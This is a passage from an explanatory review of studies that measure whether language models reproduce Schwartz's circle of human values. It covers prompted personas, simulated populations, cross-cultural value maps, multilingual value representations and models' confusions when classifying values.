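| Plain | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Name | A title and surname to answer as | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Character | A short description that the model wrote earlier | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value | A value to hold, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 |

If misfit runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in Procrustes analysis, 19 randomly scattered points would have an average misfit of about 0.92, so GPT-4's worst result with the plain prompt is no better than chance. This doesn't mean that its values are disordered, because there was little variation between the plain sessions to correlate. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, and the only planned difference between these sessions was whether the items described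 men or women. One Gemma model gave some values exactly the same score in every session, so correlations for those values couldn't be calculated.

Prompts that named a value produced the best or nearly the best fit in every model. Their wording came from a different questionnaire, so they did not repeat the items the model then rated. The fit was still good when the researchers gave the Llama models one question at a time instead of all at once, with a misfit of only 0.14 to 0.18.

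### Why naming a value produces a circle

To explain this result, Rozen and colleagues lined up each model's answers by the value named in the prompt and averaged them. The named value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and scores fell towards the opposite side of the circle. The averaged scores followed a curve close to a sine wave in every model except the smaller Gemma.

A simplified example with Schwartz's four groups shows how such answers form a circle. Suppose naming a group raises its score by 1, lowers the opposite group's score by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged.

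| Group named in the prompt | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Self-transcendence | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conservation | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Self-enhancement | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Each column contains one group's scores across the four sessions. The columns for openness and conservation are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1. Openness and self-transcendence never change in the same session, so their correlation is 0. The scaling program therefore places the four groups at the corners of a square, in Schwartz's order.

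The same holds for any number of evenly spaced values. Let θᵢ be the angle of value i on the circle and φ the angle of the value named in the prompt. If scores fall off as a cosine around the named value, then

s(i, φ) = mᵢ + a cos(θᵢ − φ),

where mᵢ is the model's average score for value i and a is the strength of the prompt's effect. Suppose the researcher names every value equally often. The covariance between values i and j is the average product of their deviations from mᵢ and mⱼ:

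a² × average of [cos(θᵢ − φ) × cos(θⱼ − φ)] = (a²/2) × average of [cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + cos(θᵢ + θⱼ − 2φ)].

The last term averages to zero as φ goes round the circle, which leaves (a²/2) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Each value's variance is this expression with i = j, or a²/2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

r(i, j) = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

The correlation between two values is thus the cosine of the angle between them, which is the pattern of a perfect circle. If random noise in the answers were equally strong for every value, it would shrink all the correlations by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

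The scores don't have to follow a cosine exactly. Suppose they follow cos x + 0.3 cos 2x, where x is the distance from the named value and the second term is a faster wave that distorts the curve. The correlation between values an angle d apart is then (cos d + 0.09 cos 2d)/1.09, because the calculation squares the strength of each wave. A 30% distortion in the answers becomes a 9% distortion in the correlations, so the map looks more regular than the answers used to make it.

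### What the model contributes

This population is varied because the researcher's prompts name values from all the way around Schwartz's circle. If the prompts named only stimulation and its exact opposite, the cosine rule would make nearly every correlation 1 or −1, and the values would collapse into two clusters, even though the model's knowledge would be the same.

However, the prompts alone don't guarantee a circle. If a model raised only the named value and left the other 18 unchanged, every pair of values would have the same correlation, −1/18, and the map would have no meaningful order. To produce the circle, the model has to infer that somebody who loves new experiences probably also values pleasure and cares less about rules, although the prompt mentions neither. This is good evidence that models have learned how values go together in people and use this when they portray someone.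 Some of the inference may be easy, because related items are worded similarly.

The formula also shows why these portrayals reveal almost nothing about the model's own values. The model's priorities could enter the formula only through mᵢ, which disappears from the correlations. A model that leaned strongly towards security and another that leaned towards pleasure would produce identical circles if both could play the 19 characters.

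Prompts that name no value are a harder test. Given only a title and surname, the smaller Gemma model had a misfit of 0.12 at the higher temperature, almost as good as its 0.11 with named values. The larger Gemma did slightly better with demographic details (0.15) than with named values (0.17). Both Gemma models apparently linked a few social facts to a coherent set of values. But Gemini Pro and the smaller Llama had misfits of 0.57 or more when given names, so not all models of that time could do this.

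### Simulated populations

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They prompted the models with each of Schwartz's ten original values and combined the answers in several mixtures. One mixture was meant to resemble a real population, in which some values are more common than others and, according to research the paper cites, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. It weighted the answers from each value prompt by the share of people for whom that value is dominant, and the remaining 53% were answers the model gave without a value prompt.

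This mixture matched the human map best, with an average fit of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Equal weights for the ten prompts gave 0.79, and the other mixtures scored between these two or slightly below 0.79. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model is a good stand-in for people without a dominant value. The derivation suggests a less interesting reason for the good fit. If the unprompted answers are close to the average of the prompted ones, adding them shrinks every variance and covariance by the same factor and leaves the correlations nearly unchanged. Adding them would then barely lower the fit, whether or not they resembled real people's answers.

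The more novel part of the study concerns the links between values and behaviour. People who value benevolence, for example, tend to give more to charity. The researchers gave the prompted models five further tests and compared the table of correlations between values and behaviours with the human one. The two tables correlated at 0.78 for a game about sharing money with a charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for choosing causes to support and 0.39 for helpfulness. In a separate test, models prompted to value conservation or self-enhancement agreed more with conservative political statements, as people with those values do.

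These results show that the models' knowledge of values extends well beyond the wording of one questionnaire. But the "behaviours" are only answers to questions about behaviour. The models also answered the value and behaviour tests separately, so the link between the two is the value named in both prompts. The study shows that prompting a model for benevolence changes its answers about donations in a human-like way, but it does not show that a model's own benevolence leads it to donate.

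In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the named value with a questionnaire completed by a model with a value prompt, so each model had to infer the values from the answers. GPT-OSS-120B matched human links between values and behaviour slightly better this way than with a named value, at 0.68 compared with 0.66. Llama 3 70B did almost as well as before, but Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17, and the average across models fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Some models can therefore infer a person's likely behaviour from a page of ratings. This is closer to understanding than following a one-line description, because the model has to find the pattern before it can apply it.

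### Answers without an assigned character

To learn about a model's own values, researchers have to question it without assigning it a character, then check that the same patterns appear outside the questionnaire. In their review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) say it is fundamentally uncertain whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. They use the word only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without assuming any psychological state behind them. Even this modest definition requires a pattern to appear in more than one kind of response.

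In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models. They used 104 real requests for advice, opinions and ideas, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked many of the replies to particular values by asking 681 people how closely each reply resembled their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write each reply, and used these likelihoods to rank the ten values. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The rankings from replies correlated with the two questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28.

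People's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods are at least somewhat related. The models also tended to give similar ratings to questionnaire items meant to measure the same value. The intended value explained 53% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 23% by chance. It explained only about 4% of the variation in the probabilities of the replies, no more than chance. Because the replies were prewritten, their probabilities may miss preferences that would show in a model's own wording.

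Song and colleagues suspected that models recognise what a questionnaire is asking about. When asked directly to identify the value behind an item or a reply, models scored an average of 0.69 for items and 0.09 for replies, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the values less obvious. With the original items, instruction tuning had raised the share of variation explained by the intended value from 42% to 61% in four pairs of models. With the rewritten items, the share was about 45% both before and after tuning. Tuning seems to have taught these models to respond consistently to values that they can easily recognise, though four pairs are a small sample.

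In the same study, models told to answer as, say, a person over 80 or a left-wing voter changed their questionnaire scores in roughly the same direction as the corresponding human groups differ from the average. The average similarity was 0.60, where 1 means the same pattern of change. The same instructions also changed how likely the models were to write the various replies, but the average similarity of those changes to the human pattern was −0.03. A simulated population can therefore show human-like differences on a questionnaire but lose them in ordinary conversation.

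Other formats agree with each other better. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, choose between pairs of them, and write their own answer. Ratings convincingly predicted later choices in ten of the 17 model configurations with enough usable data. When the ten values were ranked separately for each format, the median correlation was 0.73 between a model's ratings and its choices, but only 0.43 between its ratings and its written answers.

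Part of that drop may come from the measurement, because the program that scored written answers found no value in nearly half of them. For the same reason, Chetvergov and colleagues decline to combine the formats into one profile. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite an even lower figure from that study, a median correlation of 0.04 between a model's questionnaire answers and the values in its free-text answers. Models do have some stable preferences, since their ratings and choices agree, but their questionnaire answers are poor predictors of what they will write.

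### Fifty models as fifty people

Researchers can also treat each model as one respondent instead of assigning it characters. Differences between respondents then come from how companies built and trained the models, not from a list of prompts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) collected answers from 106 models, which would be a respectable sample size for a study of humans. Researchers can compare the models' value profiles with those of different countries.

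However, models differ in ways that people do not. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotions and well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between models' scores. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to agree with socially desirable statements. Related models could be far apart on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, while the highest score of any model was 8.1.

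This could easily distort a map of values. An item about having a good time describes a pleasure, while one about protecting nature describes something admirable. A model that avoids claiming human experiences might rate the first item low without caring less about pleasure than other models do. Across 50 models, hedonism and universalism could then appear opposed because of how companies train models to talk about themselves. The raters' judgements of the items on qualities such as inner experience and desirability explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly the items were related to the shared dimension.

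According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), two studies of personality tests found that models' answers did not group into the traits the tests measure in people, and one study of a value test had similarly poor results. A model's score for "security" may therefore not measure what a person's score does, even if the questions are identical.

### Ranking 140 statements

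A model can rate every admirable value highly on a questionnaire, but a forced ranking makes it choose among them. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which respondents arrange statements in columns from most to least important, with a fixed number of places in each column. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's nineteen values. Twelve models from four companies, with no assigned character, sorted the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures.

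The people's sorts fell into three typical viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Each statement has three coordinates, one for its place in each viewpoint. The researchers also computed three coordinates for each statement from a model's repeated sorts, then rotated one set of points to fit the other. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 matched the people best, with a correlation of 0.37. Unrelated sets of 140 points would average about 0.12 because of the rotation alone, and several models scored near or below that.

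This evidence against a human-like structure is weaker than it looks, because the human and model coordinates measure different things. The human coordinates describe what three groups of people consider important, while the model's describe how its ranking varies across repeats of the same prompt, which may be little more than noise. A model that ranked the statements exactly like a typical person every time would have no coordinates. Two Qwen models gave identical rankings every time, and Zheng and colleagues rightly report these models' match with the human structure as undefined instead of zero.

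A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest of the three correlations. Across models, the median was only 0.14 and the maximum 0.33. In Rozen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, models' average scores often correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking of nineteen values. Matching a human ranking of 140 separate statements is harder, because differences between items for the same value are no longer averaged out, and agreeing that dominance matters least raises the correlation less.

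Consistent models were not necessarily more human-like. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated rankings correlated at 0.98 or more, yet its match with the human structure was at most 0.07. GPT-5.1's repeated rankings correlated at less than 0.5. When the researchers reworded its prompt, its average rankings before and after the change correlated at only 0.10 or 0.30, depending on the temperature. That comparison used just three sorts per wording, but it suggests that a single ranking from GPT-5.1 is weak evidence of any lasting priorities.

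### Values from models' own words

All these tests use categories that psychologists developed for people. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find categories that suit models better. Psychologists have long built lists of traits and values from dictionaries, on the assumption that a language has words for whatever matters to its speakers. Ye and colleagues applied this idea to text written by models. They used other models to identify the values expressed in the text, then removed near-duplicates, which left 123 values, such as equity, boldness and timeliness.

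Next, to find out which of these values go together, the researchers gave 33 models 123 requests for advice and had another model judge which values the answers supported or opposed. They then grouped values that rose and fell together into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The factors also formed a circle, with social responsibility near rule-following and opposite risk-taking.

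Ye and colleagues report that their system fits the data better than Schwartz's. On one common index of fit, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for his four groups and 0.23 for his ten values. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so none of the systems fits well. On another measure of fit, the new system did slightly worse than Schwartz's. The new system predicted which of two models was safer with 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for the four groups, but the margins of error overlap.

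The circle has a more serious problem. Thirty-three models are too few to work out how 123 values are related, so the researchers gave each model 21 different prompts and counted the results as 693 subjects. One prompt was the standard "You are a helpful assistant." The other 20, which used Rozen and colleagues' wording, each told the model to answer as an assistant that desires a particular value. Nineteen of these values were Schwartz's, and the other was animal welfare.

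The study's prompts therefore reintroduced Schwartz's theory, which had been removed from its list of values. If a model told to desire excitement recommends bold choices and disregards rules, risk-taking and rule-following will become opposites, just as stimulation and conformity do in the mixture derivation. Any new value that a model associates with part of Schwartz's circle will tend to end up in that part of the map. A single model also scored every answer on all 123 values, so its own associations between "equity" and "empathy" could add to their correlation.

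Five factors are also very few for testing a circle, because they have only ten correlations among them. In its most flexible form, the researchers' circular model has ten adjustable numbers: four for the factors' relative positions, five for how strongly each factor follows the pattern, and one for how quickly correlations fall with distance. It can therefore fit almost any plausible set of ten correlations. A single scale from cautious to bold may also explain the result, because social responsibility, rule-following and rationality all correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking.

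### Would a different circle be better evidence?

If a future study found a convincing circle in factors taken from models' own writing, without any value prompts, it would strengthen the case that models have learned something general about how goals conflict. The wording of Schwartz's questionnaire could not have produced the circle, and a model could not have memorised it from his diagram if nobody had named the factors before.

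The same finding would make a match with Schwartz's circle less impressive. If many different sets of values form circles, a circle alone does not favour his theory over others. The order of values around the circle would still count as evidence, provided that researchers predicted it before seeing the data. On Schwartz's circle, for example, concern for others and appetite for risk are neighbouring motives, so social responsibility and risk-taking should be roughly unrelated. In Ye and colleagues' data, they were opposed. This may be a real difference between models and people, or chatbots may have learned to give advice that is both considerate and cautious.

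The 33 models' answers to the standard prompt could give a first indication. With so few models, chance alone would typically move the correlation between two unrelated factors about 0.18 away from zero, so only strong relations would be detectable. If risk-taking and rule-following were still clearly opposed, the opposition would reflect differences between the models. If the opposition disappeared, the value prompts would probably explain most of the published circle's shape.

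## Cross-cultural data as a test

The pooled human map, the usual benchmark for language models, resembles most countries' maps. A model can therefore match a country's map without any information about that country. A program that printed the pooled map for every country would match 40 of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups on both dimensions, by their standard.

The circle recurs in dozens of cultures, which is good evidence for Schwartz's theory because an accident of one culture would not reappear in so many others. But because the circle hardly varies, matching it does not show whether a model has learned how cultures differ. Suppose that a country's table of correlations between values is the pooled table plus an unrelated deviation with a tenth of the pooled table's variance. The pooled table then correlates with the country's table at 1/√1.1, or 0.95. A model that reproduced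 the country's table exactly would score 1, only 0.05 higher. That difference is smaller than the 0.06 by which the highest score in Abootorabi and colleagues' study fell when they drew new examples.

A more demanding test would ignore what countries share and ask whether a model can predict how they differ.

### How countries differ

The best-documented departure from the circle is a flattening toward one main division of values. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) combined ten surveys covering 104 countries and calculated how the four higher-order groups of values correlate within each country. In most countries, the main division was between social concerns (self-transcendence and conservation) and personal ones (openness to change and self-enhancement). The circle's other division, between growth and self-protection, was pronounced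 only in more economically developed countries.

Openness and self-transcendence are neighbours on the circle, yet they mostly correlated negatively. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts only that neighbours correlate more positively, or less negatively, than opposites do. The correlation was weaker in richer countries, where knowing that someone loves novelty is little help in predicting their concern for others. In poorer countries, people who love novelty tend to be somewhat less concerned about others.

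On a map, the weaker division squeezes the circle into an ellipse. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall analysed 98 samples from 33 countries and found such ellipses in the less developed ones. In Eastern Europe, only the opposition between social and personal concerns remained. Rudnev and colleagues review other research in which the Nordic and Germanic countries came much closer to the theoretical circle. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines, which matched the circle least well in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, deviated on the same dimension.

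Countries also differ in which combinations of values people hold. In an earlier European study by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, about 20% of respondents rated both openness and self-transcendence highly. This group was larger in richer countries, and some poorer countries had no respondents in it. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people focus on self-protection when survival is uncertain, while prosperity lets more of them pursue growth as well. The pattern held when they controlled for education and income inequality.

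Value priorities are also largely shared across cultures. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that benevolence usually ranks highest and power lowest in every culture, and that cultures differ mainly in how strongly they endorse less popular values such as power. A model that gave every country the same ranking would therefore be mostly right. A more informative test is whether the model can predict where people care more about power than usual.

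### 106 models and 95,000 people

*Do LLMs Have Values?* compared models with about 95,000 people who took part in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The survey asks about religion, politics, economics and social life. Each of the 106 models answered 242 of the survey's questions in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers converted the people's and models' answers into scores for Schwartz's ten original values.

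The advanced models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Two people were on average 0.53 apart, while the leading closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean and the open ones 0.75. Nine of the twelve closed models were closest to the rarest of five human types, which made up 10.5% of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine came from OpenAI, so they are not independent cases.

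These results depend on how the researchers linked survey questions to values, which they did by a majority vote of five language models. Four of the five (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were also among the models whose values the study measured. One survey question asks how important friends are in a person's life. In Schwartz's theory, this would most naturally express benevolence, but all five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity. The researchers treat unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models that learned from similar text can easily share a mistake. This mistake also distorts the circle, because stimulation and conformity belong to opposing groups and every answer about friends moves both scores in the same direction.

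The human results suggest that the problem affects more than one question. Power came second in the study's human average, although it usually comes last. This may be because a value's score depends on how easy its questions are to agree with. If most people accept the statements that the models assigned to power, power will score highly even among people who don't value it much. The researchers also did not centre each person's scores, so differences in how people use rating scales remain in the data.

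Researchers could check the mapping against the fifth and sixth waves of the same survey, which included a direct measure of Schwartz's values. Rudnev and colleagues used that measure for about 145,000 respondents. The check would involve applying the mapping to the questions that those waves share with the seventh, then comparing each person's calculated score for benevolence with the directly measured one.

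Until somebody does this, the value names in these results deserve little trust. The gap between models and people is more credible, because both answered the same questions and were scored with the same formula. Studies that do not use this mapping also find that models are unusually uniform. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found wide variation within every country. When answering in English, nearly all models fell in the corner of a standard map of cultural values that represents secular attitudes and self-expression. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with survey data and found that the models understated the disagreement between countries and generally rated behaviour as more acceptable than people did.

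The claim that models fail to reflect human diversity needs qualifying. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compares variation between people with variation in a single model's answers across contexts. One person answering in 625 contexts would probably also vary less than a whole nation. The study also did not ask the models to answer as people from particular countries, so it measured their default priorities. A model whose default priorities vary little could still know in detail how Swedes differ from Ghanaians.

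### Does a language bring its culture with it?

One way to look for such knowledge is to question a model in different languages. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers about values differ systematically between languages. They wrote 4,296 questions based on 87 values, such as whether the respondent would put their own needs before the community's, and asked 15 models to answer them in up to 25 languages. They then translated all the answers into English and trained a program to recognise which model had produced an answer and in which language.

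The program chose correctly among 127 combinations of model and language about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance and 4% for the best general-purpose embedding. Its accuracy was below 3% on questions that had nothing to do with values, so it did not rely only on general style. Some of its success may come from telling models apart, since a program that always recognised the model and guessed the language would be right about 12% of the time. Machine translation may also leave traces of the original language. Even if neither explains the result, it shows only that a model's Korean answers differ from its English ones, not that they resemble the answers Koreans would give.

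Other evidence suggests that they may not. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, and measured how strongly four models agreed with the action that upheld the value. If a question in Chinese evoked Chinese culture, agreement should be highest in Chinese. Among the four languages with detailed results, none of the models agreed most strongly in Chinese.

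| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral's low score in Chinese may reflect its weaker command of the language. The dilemmas also don't distinguish well between cultures, because they usually set the Chinese value against personal or short-term gain, which people elsewhere would often reject too. But *Clash of Languages* (2026) found a similar lack of pattern in politics. Changing the language of a prompt shifted models' political leanings, but a difference between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. The pairs of languages with the most similar leanings also tended to come from different cultural regions.

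### One concept or mostly English?

A model's internal value directions may vary less between languages than its answers do. Directions computed in one language often steer the model in others, which suggests that the model uses at least partly the same representations of values across languages. The shared part could be a general concept that the model has abstracted from many languages, or an essentially English concept that it applies to text in every language.

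*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared directions for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, across 16 languages. The results depended on the models' training data. In a Llama 2 model trained on about 90% English text, the English directions differed from those of the other languages, which resembled one another. In BLOOMZ, whose training data was more balanced across languages, the outliers were the four languages with the least text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa. Among languages with similar amounts of text, related languages had more similar directions.

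The Llama 2 result counts against the simplest version of the English explanation, which predicts that other languages will closely copy English. But directions from English often recognised a concept in other languages at least as well as those languages' own directions did, while the reverse was less common. This fits a model that learned most about these concepts from English.

Neither result reveals much about culture, because the researchers machine-translated the texts in the other 15 languages from English. A Swahili sentence about fairness described the same situation as its English original, so the texts were unlikely to show differences between what Swahili and English speakers consider fair. The researchers acknowledge this and leave cultural differences to later work.

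Researchers could distinguish the two explanations better by training one set of word embeddings only on Finnish and another only on Vietnamese, removing translated texts from both, and mapping the values in each. If both maps showed the circle, English could not be responsible. If the circle appeared only in models that had also read a lot of English, the English explanation would be much more likely.

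Human value maps differ between societies, so a model that had learned how values relate in each society should have a flatter circle for some languages than for others. Identical maps in every language would count against the idea that models understand different cultures.

### Predicting a country's deviation

A test of cultural knowledge should give no credit for the pooled circle. For country *k*, let H(k, i, j) be the correlation between values *i* and *j* among its people, and let A(k, i, j) be the average of that correlation over all the other countries. The country's deviation is

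D(k, i, j) = H(k, i, j) − A(k, i, j).

The researcher then computes value directions from text in the country's language and measures the similarity between each pair. Subtracting the pair's average similarity in the other languages gives the model's predicted deviation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual deviations across all pairs of values, averaged over countries. A model with the same map in every language fails because it predicts zero deviation for every pair, even if its map is a perfect circle.

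Suppose that openness and self-transcendence correlate at −0.10 in Finland, −0.40 in Ukraine and −0.25 on average elsewhere (these numbers are invented). Finland and Ukraine then deviate from the average by +0.15 and −0.15. If the model's similarities for the same pair are 0.05 in Finnish, −0.15 in Ukrainian and −0.05 on average, it predicts deviations of +0.10 and −0.10. The model gets credit for this pair even though none of its raw figures match the human ones.

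The texts should be original writing, since translations would carry the values of their source. Each country should have a language largely to itself, because Spanish text, for example, cannot be used to distinguish Ecuador from Argentina or Spain. Shuffling the country names would show what score to expect by chance, and comparing two random halves of each country's respondents would show how much of that country's deviation is noise. Schwartz and Cieciuch had about 1,090 respondents per group, so the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03. Only deviations well above that size are worth predicting.

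A model might score well just by associating Ukrainian with a poorer country than Finnish, because the flattening of the circle varies with economic development. Researchers should therefore control for national income, geography and the relatedness of languages, then test whether the model explains any of the remaining deviation.

The survey results also have to be new to the model. Data from the World Values Survey are public, and Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) published scores on Schwartz's ten values for managers and professionals in 50 societies in an open-access article. A model may have read such results. The safest choice is a survey conducted after the model's training cutoff.

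Success would be more informative than failure. People who write a lot online are not a representative sample of a country, and their values may be related to one another differently from those of survey respondents. A model could therefore learn the structure in their writing accurately and still get the national deviation wrong.

No published study appears to have run this test. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Culture Within*, which used everyday situations from 75 countries, such as a host in Indonesia receiving a wrapped present. For each country, they averaged a model's activations over prompts that named it, then measured the distances between these averages. They compared these distances with ones based on 33 questions and two summary scores from the World Values Survey, which covered 43 of the countries. The correlations were 0.34 for a Llama model, 0.28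 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. After the researchers removed the influence of geography, the correlations fell to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44, and none of 2,000 shuffles of the country names produced correlations as high.

This is good evidence that models encode something about cultural differences beyond geography, but weaker evidence about values. The prompts were in English and named the country, so the models could draw on what they had read about a country instead of what its people write. The survey data were public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the analysis did not control for national wealth. The situations also came from descriptions of each country's customs, so countries with similar customs had similar prompts. Repeating the analysis without the countries' names would show how much this similarity matters. The distances measure differences between countries' average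 answers, not how values relate to one another within each country.

Arif and colleagues also tested whether models rely on what they encode about a country. In one situation, a colleague in Thailand presents a plan full of errors, and the documented custom is to point them out indirectly. When the prompt named only the country, 58% to 75% of each model's open-ended answers across all situations followed the documented custom. When the prompt also stated a false custom, such as that Thais criticise one another directly, the share fell to between 16% and 43%. Llama still had the correct information but followed the prompt instead. The false custom barely changed the distances between countries in Llama's encoding, and preventing the model from using the false statement while it answered raised its share from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt named only the country.

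## Recognising values and acting on them

Llama's answers in Arif and colleagues' study show that a model's behaviour can differ from what it encodes, so mapping its values cannot replace testing its behaviour. Researchers have tested whether models can identify the value a text expresses, and whether models' behaviour matches their stated values.

### Which values models confuse

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The models had to name the three values each text expressed most clearly, starting with the clearest. For example, one text says that people need to study and acquire knowledge on their own. The correct answer is self-direction, which the model GLM-4.7-Flash ranked first, ahead of stimulation and benevolence.

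Twenty of the 21 model runs produced usable answers reliably enough to analyse. Their first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. Google's Gemma-4-26B did best; its first choice was correct 85.9% of the time.

To test whether the errors followed the circle, the researchers compared them with shuffled errors. Shuffling preserved how many errors each model made on each value and how often it wrongly chose each label, so a model that overused "security" still overused it. The table groups the 6,153 errors by how far the chosen value was from the correct one.

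| Position of the chosen value | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the correct value | 50.9% | 24.4% |
| Two to four steps away | 42.7% | 64.8% |
| Opposite the correct value | 6.4% | 10.8% |

When a model wrongly put a neighbour of the correct value first, the correct value was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors. Random second and third choices would include the correct value about 22% of the time.

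A model would make errors like these if it knew the circle but slightly misjudged where a text belongs on it, or if it had blurred categories and no knowledge of the circle. Somebody who has never seen a colour wheel will still mistake turquoise for blue more often than for orange, because turquoise looks more like blue.

The two explanations make different predictions about distant values. If models misjudge a value's position, they should choose wrong values steadily less often as distance increases, whereas if they blur neighbours together, they should choose all the other wrong values about equally rarely. Models chose neighbours 2.1 times as often as in the shuffled data, values two to four steps away 0.66 times as often, and opposites 0.59 times as often, so nearly all the structure is a preference for neighbours. Grouping the three middle distances could hide a steadier decline, but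 the errors provide little evidence that models treat opposing values differently from unrelated ones.

A better test would use the cases that models got right. If a model has learned the circle, its second and third choices should tend to be the correct value's two neighbours. In the example about studying, GLM chose stimulation, which is next to self-direction, but missed universalism, the other neighbour. Chetvergov and colleagues have released the models' answers, so other researchers could run this test on all 1,000 texts.

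### Errors in one direction

Distance on a circle is the same in both directions, but many of the errors were not.

| Pair of values | First mistaken for second | Second mistaken for first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity and security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition and conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation and hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The circle can explain why models confuse these pairs, but not why they make three of the four confusions mostly in one direction. Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts that at least half the models got wrong in the same way. In 23 of them, models interpreted concern for everyone as care for particular people, for example by treating a demand for equal access to something as a story about charity. In others, they mistook protection for domination, or rule-following for a wish for safety.

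The prompt listed only the names of the values, without definitions, so these mistakes may not be failures of understanding. Schwartz's theory separates universalism from benevolence by whose welfare is at stake, and limits benevolence to people one is close to. In ordinary English, "benevolence" also includes kindness to strangers. A model could understand that a text demands fair treatment for everyone and still choose "benevolence" because it is using the everyday meaning. This would also explain why the opposite mistake is rare.

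Definitions do not remove the difficulty, however. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave three language models a one-line definition of each of the nineteen values and asked which values, if any, a sentence from a news article or political manifesto expressed. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which measures how well a system finds the sentences that express each value without raising false alarms, averaged across the values. A perfect score is 1. The best score from a language model was 0.24, while a far smaller model trained on this task reached 0.31. The task is harder than the Russian one because about half of the sentences express no value.

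Both of these results include help from a collection of 58 short notes on the values, some of which explain how to tell similar values apart. Adding the two notes most relevant to the sentence raised the language models' scores by about 0.02. In a test with Gemma 3 12B, two notes chosen at random helped little or not at all. The model could apply some distinctions better when given the relevant note, so its difficulty may partly be in identifying which distinction matters.

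### What people disagree about

People also find it hard to choose a single value for a text. Twelve annotators labelled the Russian texts, two per text, with a guide that gave definitions and examples. The two annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. Their individual choices matched the official answer 78.1% of the time.

Gemma-4-26B did better than that, but this doesn't mean that it recognises values better than people. Two other models had produced the official answers, and the researchers kept only texts on which both agreed, so a model can score well by sharing those two models' tendencies. Doubtful official answers don't fully explain the errors, though. On the 611 texts where both annotators independently supported the official answer, the average score rose only from 68.3% to 70.6%, and the most robust confusions remained.

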